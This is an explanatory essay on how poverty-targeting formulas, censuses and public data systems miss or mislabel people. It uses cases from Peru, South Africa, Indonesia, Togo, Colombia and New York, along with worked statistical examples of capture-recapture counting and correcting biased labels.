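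In a hypothetical country, the poverty cut-off is $100 per person a month. The Torres family has five members, an earth floor and a motorcycle. Elena, a 72-year-old widow, lives alone in the house her husband finished while he was still earning. She has unplugged the refrigerator to save money.

| Trait | Weight | Torres family | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Concrete floor | +30 | 0 | 30 |
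| Refrigerator | +25 | 0 | 25 |
| Motorcycle | +35 | 35 | 0 |
| Each person after the first | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **85** | **145** |
| Real consumption per person | | $115 | $60 |

The Torres family qualifies even though Mr Torres has just found work on a building site and the family now lives above the poverty line, which is an inclusion error. Elena is far below the line and gets nothing, which is an exclusion error. Both errors occurred even though staff recorded every trait correctly. The formula assigns each household roughly the average consumption of households with the same traits, and traits such as the type of floor change much more slowly than income.

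The formula also tends to overestimate what the poorest people consume. If the traits account for half the variation in consumption, a household that consumes $60 less than average will typically get a score only $30 below average. Better weights can't remove this effect, because it comes from the variation that the traits don't explain.

Researchers usually report the exclusion error as the share of poor households that a programme misses, and the inclusion error as the share of its recipients who are not poor. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households are poor and a programme has 200 places. If the formula gives 120 places to poor households, both errors are 40 per cent. With 300 places, it might reach 150 poor households. The exclusion error would fall to 25 per cent, but the inclusion error would rise to 50 per cent. A government that fears headlines about undeserving recipients will prefer a low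 cut-off, which admits fewer households and leaves out more of the poor.

### How Peru classifies a household

Peru adopted a proxy means test in 2004. Its Household Targeting System (SISFOH, in Spanish) classifies households as not poor, poor or extremely poor, and several programmes use this classification. One of them, Pensión 65, pays a pension to people aged 65 and over living in extreme poverty.

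Municipalities collect the information. Each of 1,891 local registration units has someone responsible for it, even in the smallest places, and in late 2024 surveyors were still filling in paper forms, which Paulini said embarrassed him. Before anyone uses the form, the central office checks the household against four databases, in this order:

1. private health insurance
2. vehicles
3. public-sector pay
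4. electricity consumption

A household that fails any of these four checks counts as not poor, and the office calculates a score from the form only for the rest. The formula's weights vary by region, because the signs of poverty in Lima differ from those in the mountains.

Paulini defended the checks with figures from the national survey. Only about 3 per cent of households with a vehicle less than ten years old are poor, so a rule that rejects all of them is right about 97 per cent of the time, much more often than most proxies. But it rejects the poor households among them without considering the state of their homes. Paulini acknowledged that some people let a relative register a car in their name as a favour, and that the insurance regulator's data were sometimes out of date. He also said that, contrary to popular belief, owning a plot of land or a small shop, or having a loan, does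 not disqualify anyone, and that a person in a rich district of Lima can count as extremely poor.

A classification lasts four years in towns, six in rural areas and eight in remote parts of the Amazon, on the theory that living conditions change faster in towns. A family can ask for a new one sooner if its circumstances change. But if a wage-earning father dies a few months after the survey and nobody tells the municipality, the register may still list him years later.

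### Whose budget pays for Esther's meals

The committee asked about people who live on charity in a relative's home. Paulini answered with the hypothetical case of Esther, a 70-year-old woman who moves in with her cousin José, his wife and their son. José's household is classified as poor, which is not enough to qualify for Pensión 65.

If José shares the family's budget with Esther, she becomes a member of his household and gets the same classification as everyone else in it. Her presence makes the home more crowded, which might move all four of them into the extreme poverty category. If José lends her a small room but can't support her, and she eats at a nearby soup kitchen, she is a household of one, and the surveyor scores only her and her room.

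The same woman in the same house can therefore get a pension or not, depending on how a surveyor understands the family's arrangements. Paulini said surveyors had to be very skilled to notice the difference. Even a skilled one would find it hard if José pays for her food in some months and not in others.

To investigate how poverty registers work in practice, journalists at the Peruvian outlet Salud con lupa sent 16 public information requests, interviewed former officials and researchers, and visited pensioners in Lima, Ucayali and Arequipa. They report in *The Path Behind the Invisibles Project* that surveyors often lacked proper training and had little supervision. The outcome could depend on an old appliance, a misunderstood answer or a house that the occupant did not own. Older people who lived with relatives could appear well off in the register even when nobody looked after them.

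Between 2020 and June 2025, Pensión 65 removed more than 81,000 older people and later took them back. Some learned of it only at the bank, when staff told them there was no deposit. Many had to go through a long appeal. Peru's Comptroller General also found that officials had removed some people because of unverified reports that they were dead, and those pensioners then had to prove they were alive. Neither the ministry nor the pension programme answered the journalists' questions.

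Salud con lupa treats the reinstatements as clear evidence that many of these people should never have lost their pensions. This is convincing for people who won an appeal when their circumstances hadn't changed. The total number of reinstatements is a less exact measure of error, since some people may have let a classification expire and then renewed it, and others may have become poor again. It also leaves out everyone who gave up, died while waiting or never got onto the programme. The total could therefore overstate wrongful removals and still be far below the number of people the system wrongly excluded.

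### Why the urban poor were missing

For years SISFOH mainly registered families that wanted help and went to the municipality to request a classification. Paulini told the committee that this failed in the pandemic because social programmes had concentrated on the countryside, so poor people in cities had little reason to register. When the government used the register to pay emergency grants, many of them were not on it. He remembered television interviews with people who were plainly poor and could not understand why they had received nothing.

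Politicians and officials had created this gap long before the pandemic. Maco (2025), in *Lock-in from within*, interviewed 16 policymakers and experts about Juntos, a programme that pays poor families whose children attend school and health check-ups. Juntos served only rural areas for its first 15 years, although similar programmes elsewhere in Latin America spread to cities. Finance ministry officials, who could block spending, feared that politicians would use the money to buy votes, as President Alberto Fujimori's government had done with social programmes in the 1990s. They supported Juntos in 2005 only if it was limited to very poor rural districts. A former official told Maco that this restriction left "no doubt that the beneficiaries are in extreme poverty".

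The first emergency grant, of 380 soles (about $110), went to urban households that SISFOH had classified as poor or extremely poor. Gualdi and Ong (2025), in *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, interviewed six former ministers and senior officials about what followed. Many families who had not been classified as poor had just lost their income. The Comptroller General found that mistakes affected nearly 10 per cent of recipients, but that figure leaves out the families who received nothing.

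The government then added more grants and eventually switched to a method that one former minister called "reverse targeting". It took the national identity register, removed people who still had a formal job, and paid the rest. This required much less information about each family, and coverage became almost universal.

Since then municipalities have gone door to door in the poorest parts of 228 urban districts, and by late 2024 SISFOH had registered close to nine million people in under ten months. That should reduce the undercount considerably. It won't help people who refuse to give a stranger their details, or poor households on better-off streets that the surveyors did not visit. Statisticians can estimate how many people a register still misses, but they need other data to compare it with.

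### How a definition becomes hard to change

Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, use SISFOH to argue that a political choice can become difficult to revise by democratic means once a government has written it into its databases, categories and software. They call this effect algorithmic public value lock-in. "Public value" is their term for the benefit that a service is supposed to bring to society, which people in a democracy can argue about and revise.

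They describe three changes. Officials begin to justify decisions by saying the calculation is objective. Standard categories narrow the idea of public value to what can be counted. Software applies rules rigidly where staff might once have adapted them to the case.

Gualdi and Ong's interviews show why the government kept the same categories when the pandemic came. Several programmes already relied on the classification, civil servants knew how to use it, and keeping it was quicker than rebuilding the system. A former minister said that without SISFOH the government could not have designed an emergency policy at all. Most interviewees had helped to build or run the system, so they had reason to emphasise how necessary it was.

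But much of the resistance in Peru seems to have been political, judging from Maco's account. The finance ministry could have kept Juntos out of the cities even with a paper register. The software probably made it harder to pass a change that powerful officials already opposed, but it is difficult to separate the effect of the software from that of the politics in a single country.

Peru has also changed the rules under pressure. In 2014 the social ministry accepted that SISFOH worked badly for Indigenous people who live largely without money, and gave all Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon automatic access to Juntos. In 2024 Paulini announced a new category for people who are not poor but could easily become so, and new weights calculated with AI. The lock-in is therefore partial. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, a summary of the research, advises governments to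 keep such systems open to revision but does not advise against using AI.

Changing the weights in a poverty register is easier than changing its definition of poverty. A more advanced model may predict consumption better, but it would still define poverty by consumption. Jonathan Clausen, a researcher whose work Salud con lupa used, has proposed an index for older people that also covers health, social connections and four or five other parts of life. To adopt it, Peru would have to change its forms, retrain its surveyors and decide how much loneliness should count compared with a leaking roof.

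### Jordan's ranking and South Africa's bank checks

Jordan's Takaful programme, partly funded by the World Bank, uses 57 indicators to rank families that apply for cash. The indicators included water and electricity use, and families who owned a car less than five years old were automatically ineligible. In its 2023 report *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch objected that a poor family may use more electricity because it can't afford efficient appliances. It also criticised the government for keeping the indicators' weights secret, and called for universal social protection instead.

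The World Bank's general answer is that money is limited. In a 2022 book, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, Margaret Grosh and other economists at the Bank accept that every method makes errors and none is best everywhere. They argue that a government should compare those errors with what it would lose by spreading the same money across more people. The test is reasonable, but families in Jordan can't apply it to their own case without knowing the weights used to score them.

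South Africa checks income more directly. In May 2020 it created the Social Relief of Distress grant for people with no other income or grant. The grant now pays R370 (about $23) a month, a little over half of what the country's statisticians say a person needs for food alone. Software checks each applicant's bank account and several government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the check could treat any bank deposit as income. If a woman sends her unemployed brother R700 to buy shoes for her son, the software may count the money as his income.

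The government estimated that the grant's target group was about 18.3 million people. Around 16 million received it at first, but only 5.6 million did in 2022, after new regulations required people to apply online and made many automated results final. The drop does not show how many refusals were wrong, but the state saved billions of rands while most of the people it meant to help went without the grant.

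The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. He thought the design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people, according to Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*.

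The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners told the judges that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that officials rejected 99 per cent of appeals. Both figures come from one side in the lawsuit, but if they are right, the appeals can't be correcting many of the mistakes.

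The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). At R370 a month, paying all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion, so the Treasury's figure must assume a larger grant, more recipients or both. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. They had still not ruled on 25 November, when the social development department said it could not finalise its basic income support policy until they did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

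### A formula against a village meeting

Neighbours know things that a form leaves out, such as whether a family's refrigerator is switched on. In an experiment published in 2012, Vivi Alatas and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps to choose which households receive aid. The experiment covered 640 Indonesian hamlets and neighbourhoods where the government planned to give poor households a one-time payment of about $3. The researchers randomly assigned each place to one of three methods: a proxy means test, a meeting at which residents ranked every household from richest to poorest, or a meeting followed by a test of the households ranked lowest. They had measured households' consumption beforehand.

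The formula misclassified about 30 per cent of households when poverty was defined as consumption of less than $2 a day, and the methods that used a meeting misclassified about 33 per cent. The meetings did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. People were much happier with the results of a meeting and complained less.

The residents' rankings agreed better with how households rated their own poverty, and the residents seem to have considered a family's ability to earn as well as what it was consuming that month. A villager might rank a widow with savings as poorer than a young couple who had spent theirs. This is an error by the researchers' main measure, but the villagers may just have had a different idea of poverty in mind.

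The payment was too small to give people much reason to scheme. In later work on larger Indonesian programmes, Alatas and colleagues found that local leaders and their relatives did sometimes get more than their share, but that preventing this would have improved the programmes' benefits by less than 1 per cent. In an experiment in Niger by Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer, the formula was again better at finding households with low consumption, but unlike in Indonesia, people who received nothing considered formulas more legitimate than a choice by their neighbours.

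More recent fieldwork in rural Indonesia has found large disagreements between the two methods. John McCarthy, an anthropologist of policy, and his colleagues asked villagers to rank households and compared the rankings with the recipients of the Family Hope Program, which covers about ten million families. The programme reached 44 per cent of the households that villagers considered poor in one case study and 23 per cent in another, McCarthy writes in Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* (2026). Surveyors short of time took shortcuts, and some respondents hid possessions. Village leaders sometimes redistributed the benefits informally to keep the peace.

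In response to reports of widespread errors, the government checked 12 million recipients in 2025 and removed 1.9 million households as ineligible. Protests followed, many by people who said the system was wrong about them. The official figure can't settle the argument, because officials relied on the same sort of data that the protesters disputed. Two case studies are also too few to show how common the problem is nationally.

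### Poverty estimated from phone calls

In 2020 Togo wanted to pay people who had lost work in the pandemic, but it had no poverty register. Emily Aiken and colleagues helped the government use mobile phone records instead. They surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, then trained a model to predict the answers from patterns in the records, such as how often people made calls. The model could then score millions of other subscribers without a home visit.

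In results published in 2022, the phone model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than the government's other option, which was to pay everybody in certain places or occupations, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that would have needed a full social registry. Phone data were therefore useful in an emergency when Togo had nothing better, but a poor substitute for a good survey. They also miss anyone without a phone. If an old man borrows his daughter's phone, his use counts towards her score and he has no score himself.

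Later studies compared phone data with other ways of identifying poor households. In Afghanistan, Aiken and colleagues found that phone records identified extremely poor households nearly as well as survey measures of wealth and consumption did. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone data, a proxy means test and the opinions of neighbours in Bangladesh. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone data gave better value in very large programmes because they saved the cost of visiting every home. The programme gets that saving, but the households it misses because of the extra errors go without aid.

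### What happened when officials learned the formula

Proxy means tests are supposed to stop politicians from choosing recipients. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover tested this with records from Colombia. Municipal governments there ran the interviews that a system called SISBEN used to give each household a score from 0 to 100. Households scoring 47 or below could get certain benefits.

Without cheating, the number of households should change gradually from one score to the next. In the early years it did. In the late 1990s, after local officials received the details of the formula, the number began to drop sharply exactly at the cut-off. Suppose that 1,000 households in a town score 47 and only 400 score 48. Poverty would not explain such a gap, but we would expect it if somebody had been changing answers to bring families under the line. An official who knew the weights could do this by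 recording a concrete floor as an earth one.

The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were buying support. Camacho and Conover also found that some mayors had timed the interviews around elections even before they knew the formula. The pattern shows that manipulation was widespread, but not which families benefited. Some may have been poor families whom a score calculated honestly would have missed.

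Colombia's experience is an argument for keeping the weights secret, because officials who know them can falsify a household's score. But secrecy also makes it impossible for families to find mistakes in their scores, which is the argument against it from Jordan. Sending each household a copy of its recorded answers would help families find mistakes. To detect fraud, inspectors could visit a random sample of homes just under the cut-off and check the floors against the recorded answers.

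### If the budget is fixed

Formulas may still be of some use against patronage, despite what happened in Colombia. A mayor there who wanted to reward a supporter had to falsify a form, which left evidence that two economists found years later. If he had chosen the recipients himself, there would have been no sharp drop in the data. Peru's finance officials insisted on strict rules for Juntos with this kind of abuse in mind.

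The other defence is arithmetic. Take the earlier example of 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor, and give the programme $12,000 a month.

| | Formula with 200 places | Equal payment to all |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | $60 | $12 |
| Poor households that receive it | 120 | 200 |
| Total that reaches poor households | $7,200 | $2,400 |

Even with a 40 per cent exclusion error, the formula delivers three times as much money to the poor. Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken did this calculation more carefully in 2018 with data from Indonesia and Peru. They concluded that imperfect targeting could do considerably more good than equal payments from the same budget, because each poor recipient got much more. They also counted the unfairness to people like Elena as a real harm, since a programme can pay one household and reject another that is equally poor.

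Supporters of universal benefits dispute the assumption that the budget is fixed. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998, from the history of rich countries, that taxpayers may be willing to spend more on a scheme that also pays them. Whether taxpayers in Peru or Togo would do so is less certain. Universalists also doubt that the formula's advantage is always so large. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle tested proxy means tests on data from nine African countries and found that the tests excluded many people who were not poor but also many who were. Equal payments, or payments based on simple facts such as the number of children, reduced poverty about as much as the tests did.

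McCarthy favours a more universal scheme or "simple lifecycle transfers", which go to everyone at a certain stage of life, such as childhood or old age. A pension for all Peruvians over 65 would reach Esther however José divides the food bill, and surveyors would not have to count appliances. It would also go to retired judges, but the government knows what it paid them and can take their share back through income tax. Recovering the money from a prosperous trader who has never declared an income would be much harder, and Peru began scoring households because it lacked such income records.

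## Can the missing be estimated and the data corrected?

A poverty register omits the families its surveyors never visited, but statisticians can sometimes estimate how many there are if they have a second list compiled separately.

### Two overlapping lists

Suppose a city wants to know how many people sleep on its streets. A soup kitchen has the names of 300 of them and a free clinic has the names of 200. Sixty people are on both lists, so the kitchen has listed 30 per cent of the clinic's patients. If it has also listed 30 per cent of everyone who sleeps outside, the total is 1,000:

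total = names on first list × names on second list / names on both

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different people between them, which leaves about 560 on neither. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails because someone who avoids one office tends to avoid others too. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people stay away from every service because they fear the police. Each of the other 500 has a 60 per cent chance of being on the kitchen's list and a 40 per cent chance of being on the clinic's. The lists are as long as before, but they now share 120 names.

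| | Independent lists | Half the people avoid both |
|---|---|---|
| Names on kitchen's list | 300 | 300 |
| Names on clinic's list | 200 | 200 |
| Names on both | 60 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 500 |
| True total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the same people avoid both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the lists draw on different people, for example if the clinic mainly treats people too ill to walk to the kitchen. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If misspellings hide ten of the 60 shared names, the estimate rises to 1,200.

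Statisticians can reduce these errors by estimating separately for groups that use services differently, such as men and women. They can't do this for people who fear the police unless somebody has recorded who is afraid. A third list, perhaps from a hostel, would help them test whether two of the lists are related, but not whether some people avoid all three.

### Whom the 2020 census missed

The United States has checked its censuses with this method since 1980, according to the Census Bureau's *Post-Enumeration Surveys*. The census is the first list. To make the second, interviewers return to a sample of areas after the census and record the people they find, whom staff then match with the census records.

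The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the Bureau tries to keep the two lists independent. It runs the census and the survey separately, and the survey's staff compile their own address list. The Bureau also allows for differences between groups, such as renters and owners, and corrects for people the census counted twice or should not have counted, such as babies born after census day.

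The 2020 census fell short of the survey's estimate by 0.24 per cent, or about 782,000 people, which is within the margin of error. The census was much less accurate for particular groups (Census Bureau, 2022). In the table, a minus sign means the census counted too few people.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white people | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian people | 0.00% | +2.62% |
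| Black people | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Hispanic people | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Children under 5 | −0.72% | −2.79% |

Chance could explain the changes for Black people and for people on reservations, but not those for white, Asian or Hispanic people. The census also missed 1.48 per cent of renters and overcounted homeowners by 0.43 per cent. Young children, renters and men under 50 are among the groups persistently undercounted since 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*.

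These differences matter more than the national total, because the government uses the census to divide a fixed number of seats in the House of Representatives and fixed sums of money. A census that missed 2 per cent of people everywhere would leave each state's share unchanged. The National Academies cite a simulation in which correcting the 2020 count would have given Florida three extra seats instead of one and Texas three instead of two. They advise caution, because the Bureau derived its state figures from a national model rather than estimating each state directly.

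The Bureau's second check adds up births and net migration and subtracts deaths. By this method, the census missed 5.4 per cent of children under 5, almost twice the survey's figure. One possible reason is that parents who leave a baby off the census form also fail to mention the baby to the survey's interviewer. When the same children are missing from both lists, the capture-recapture formula underestimates how many the census missed.

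### Repeated reports of the same fallen tree

City governments learn about many problems from residents who phone or use an app. New York's 311 line receives over 3 million reports a year. If the city receives few reports of broken branches from one neighbourhood, the trees there may be healthy or residents may not be reporting them, and the city has no second list of broken branches to check the reports against.

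Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two explanations using reports that cities usually treat as a nuisance. When several people report the same branch, staff mark the later reports as duplicates. The first report establishes that the branch is there. The researchers then count how many more reports arrive before an inspector deals with it:

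reporting rate = further reports / days between first report and inspection

If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for the first one is 1 divided by this rate.

In an invented example, the city receives first reports of 100 branches in Hillside and 100 in Riverside, and an inspector reaches each branch ten days later. That gives 1,000 days of observation in each neighbourhood.

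| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Further reports | 200 | 50 |
| Reports per branch per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |

The city can now also estimate how many branches fell. Suppose neighbours clear away any branch that nobody has reported within 20 days. That would happen to about 2 per cent of branches in Hillside and 37 per cent in Riverside, so 100 reported branches in each neighbourhood would mean that about 102 fell in Hillside and 158 in Riverside. Riverside would have had about one and a half times as many fallen branches as Hillside, even though the records show the same number for both.

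The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers sent to the parks department between June 2017 and June 2020. Bhandaram worked for the department, which supplied anonymised caller details so that the team could remove repeat calls by the same person. Staff had marked duplicates only for inspected problems. After cleaning, the data covered 81,638 incidents. The table gives the estimated average wait before somebody reports a problem with an average-sized tree.

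| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a pavement or sewer, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as residents of others. Reports came faster in more densely populated neighbourhoods and in those where residents were richer, more often white or more likely to have a degree. Population density did not explain the patterns by income, race and education. The team also found large differences between neighbourhoods in Chicago, where it analysed more than 900,000 reports to two departments, though some of the links with residents' characteristics differed from those in New York.

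Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the researchers knew roughly when the storm had brought trees down, they could test the model's predicted reporting delays against the real ones. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and real delays was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual incidents, it was only 0.20. The city can therefore use the method to find neighbourhoods that report slowly, but not to work out when a particular tree fell.

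The method also depends on callers acting independently, so it suits a fallen tree in a public street but not bed bugs in a flat, where the only likely callers live together and talk to each other. The model had to allow for the many incidents reported only once. It estimated that about two-thirds could never have had a second report, perhaps because the caller wanted a service, such as pruning, that no passer-by would request.

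Even so, the estimates are useful to the department. For the most dangerous problems, the typical time from the event to the repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, and slow reporting accounted for a substantial part of the delay. The department was considering sending inspectors to places where residents report slowly, without waiting for a report, and giving priority to problems that had probably gone unreported for longest.

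### Correcting a label with outside figures

A label can also be wrong for people who are in the records. Mikhaeil and colleagues give the example of a hospital that might train a model on past diagnoses to decide whom to test for diabetes, even though many people with the disease have never been diagnosed. Earlier research estimated that 29 per cent of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance.

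Suppose there are 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured people, and 100 in each group have diabetes. The records will include 84 cases among the insured and 71 among the uninsured. A model trained on these diagnoses will predict a lower rate of diabetes among the uninsured, and the hospital will test fewer of them.

Mikhaeil and colleagues' model has two layers. The first estimates how severe each person's diabetes is, which nobody observes directly. The second describes how severity leads to a diagnosis:

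diabetes if severity is 0 or more

diagnosis if severity is at least 0 + extra threshold + small personal difference

The extra threshold is higher for the uninsured, who tend to see a doctor only when their symptoms are worse. The software can't learn the thresholds from the diagnoses, because a healthy person and an undiagnosed one look the same in the records, so the researchers set the thresholds using published rates of undiagnosed disease. They also assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis.

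They tested the model on a national health survey that included blood tests. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. Adding insurance status to such a model made its predictions worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had shown extra features can do. The two-layer model gave nearly the same predictions as one trained on the blood tests.

This worked only because someone had already tested a sample of people for the disease, which nobody can do for crime. In a simulation of arrests and offending, the researchers had invented the relationship between heavy policing and crime, so they could give the model roughly the right one. When they gave it the wrong one, its errors again varied with how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood. An analyst with real arrest data can only try several assumptions and see how much the predictions change.

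The correction may also raise a legal problem. A model can adjust for the under-recording of a group only if its data identify the group's members, and American law may forbid an agency to treat people differently because of their race.

### When help changes both the outcome and the record

The diabetes model assumes that the hospital's decisions do not affect the data. But a patient in a programme for the very ill sees nurses more often, which may prevent a heart attack and leads to more bills and diagnoses. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the hospital data in which Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same cost-based score. They checked how often cost was a wrong indicator of a patient's medical need.

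| | Outside the programme | In the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without high need whose costs suggested it | 37% | 64% |
| Patients with high need whose costs did not suggest it | 39% | 13% |

A single correction for all patients would therefore be wrong for both groups. Guerdan and colleagues correct each group separately, using

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

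Suppose records show high need in 30 per cent of similar patients. If those records miss 40 per cent of real cases and wrongly flag 10 per cent of patients without high need, the true rate is 40 per cent. The method also gives extra weight to patients whose characteristics are rare among those who received the same decision, because doctors did not choose patients for the programme at random.

The equation has two unknown error rates, so an analyst needs two outside facts to find them. One could be the condition's true rate in the whole population, perhaps from a medical survey. Another could be that a particular patient certainly has the condition, or certainly does not. The researchers call these "anchor" assumptions.

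In simulations, a model trained on the true outcomes was right about 77 per cent of the time. The corrected model was right 73 to 75 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the real error rates, but about 65 to 69 per cent when it estimated them. A model that ignored both problems was right 47 to 56 per cent of the time.

A wrong anchor can make the correction inaccurate. The researchers also used data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, after deliberately altering some of the labels. One version of the method assumed that at least one person was certain to develop a chronic illness, but even the people at highest risk had only about an 85 per cent chance. The method treated the other 15 per cent as cases that the records had missed, and its estimates of the insurance's effect became much less accurate.

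The method also fails if doctors chose patients for reasons that never reached the records. A nurse may have noticed that a man seemed confused and recommended him for the programme without writing down why. Even a correct prediction of his illness would not show whether the programme helps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which Guerdan co-wrote, argues that agencies should test a model's accuracy and also what happens to people when staff use it. It cites an observational study which found that a Wisconsin system for predicting which pupils will drop out had little or no effect on how the pupils did.

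### Missing records and wrong labels compared

An agency with a limited budget may have to choose between collecting more records about a neglected group and checking the labels it already has. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of missing records and wrong labels by introducing each problem into seven datasets often used in fairness research, on subjects such as income, credit and chest X-rays. They removed people from a disadvantaged group or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, and left the test data unchanged.

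The table compares how often the models correctly identified positive cases in the two groups, such as men and women who earned over $50,000. A gap of 8 points means, for example, that a model identified 60 per cent of these men and 52 per cent of these women.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Group removed from training | A fifth of its positive labels wrong | All its positive labels wrong |
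|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| COMPAS re-arrest data, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing a group entirely often made little difference, but wrong labels could do great damage. The damage depended on how easily software could infer a person's group from the other features. Ceccon and colleagues call these features proxies, which here doesn't mean stand-ins for need or crime. Software could identify the group with an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance) in the income data and almost 1 in the X-rays, but about 0.7 in the other two datasets. A model that can identify women can learn from the false labels that women rarely earn much. If it can't identify them, it tends to miss more positive cases in both groups, and the gap between the groups grows less.

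More records can even do harm when the labels are poor. When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons if the models had no training data on the disadvantaged group. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest that agencies save scarce, carefully labelled records for testing a model. The results also apply only to training, and a family missing from a poverty register still gets no payment, however well a model predicts its income.

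Ceccon and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a dataset should add a "data bias profile" with three figures:

- the difference between the two groups' shares of the data
- how much better a model separates positive from negative cases in the advantaged group
- how well software can guess a person's group from the other features

The profile needs no outside data, which makes it easy to produce but limits its use. A high second figure could mean that officials labelled one group badly or that the groups really differ, and the researchers accept that it may be impossible to tell which. Their experiments avoided this problem by treating the original labels as correct. In the COMPAS data, those labels are re-arrests, whose accuracy is disputed.

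### Agreeing on what to count

A sample that people check by hand is usually a better guide than a profile, and random checks in fraud work use the same idea. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 case notes and marks 30 per cent as mentioning violence. Staff then read a random 500 of the notes. The model marked 150 of these, but staff find violence in only 100. The model's figure is about 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 20 per cent. Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution?* that such a sample can correct a measure however biased the AI is, because it reveals the errors directly.

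The staff still have to agree whether a shouted threat counts as violence. Dell and Rambachan point out that AI can easily draft many definitions of the same concept, but researchers have to judge which one suits their question.

The census has the same difficulty with Hispanic children under 5. The Bureau's calculations from births and migration range from a slight overcount of these children to a 14 per cent undercount, depending on the assumptions. The National Academies attribute most of this range to how babies are classified. The low estimate counts a baby as Hispanic if the mother is, while the high one does so if either parent is.

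An even more basic disagreement about the 2030 census is where people should be counted. Past censuses have counted people at their usual residence, which *Quality of the Population Estimates in Danger After 2030* (Vink, 2026) describes as the place where they spend most of their time. The Commerce Department has proposed a new rule. *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial* (Kermis and Shawber, 2026) summarises it as depending on where a person was lawfully present for the most days between 3 January and 1 April, and on whether a tax return matches. Kermis, a former branch chief at the Census Bureau, and Shawber wrote for a campaign against the proposal. On their reading, a retired couple who live in Minnesota but spend every winter in Florida could be counted in Florida.

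The National Education Policy Center's *Proposed Census Updates Could Shortchange Kids* (2026) warns that the proposed changes could cause undercounts and reduce school funding. Whether a count is an undercount depends on whom the census is supposed to include. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 100 of them without legal status, and the census records the other 900. Under the old rule, the census has missed 10 per cent of the town, but under the new rule as Kermis and Shawber describe it, the count is complete. Follow-up interviews could find all 100 people, but statisticians could not use them to determine whether the census should have counted those people.

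## Who decides what is counted, and how can it be challenged?

People can at least see who is making the decision in the argument over the 2030 census. The choices behind a public algorithm are harder to trace because several bodies usually make them.

| Who chooses | Typical choices | How the public can usually object |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Who is entitled to help | Elections, lobbying, constitutional challenges |
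| Statistical offices | Standard categories, and whom a census includes | Comments on draft rules |
| Agencies | Forms, time periods and cut-offs | Appeals and lawsuits, once a decision has hurt somebody |
| Vendors and data scientists | Labels, features and default settings | Hardly at all, unless the agency publishes the choices |

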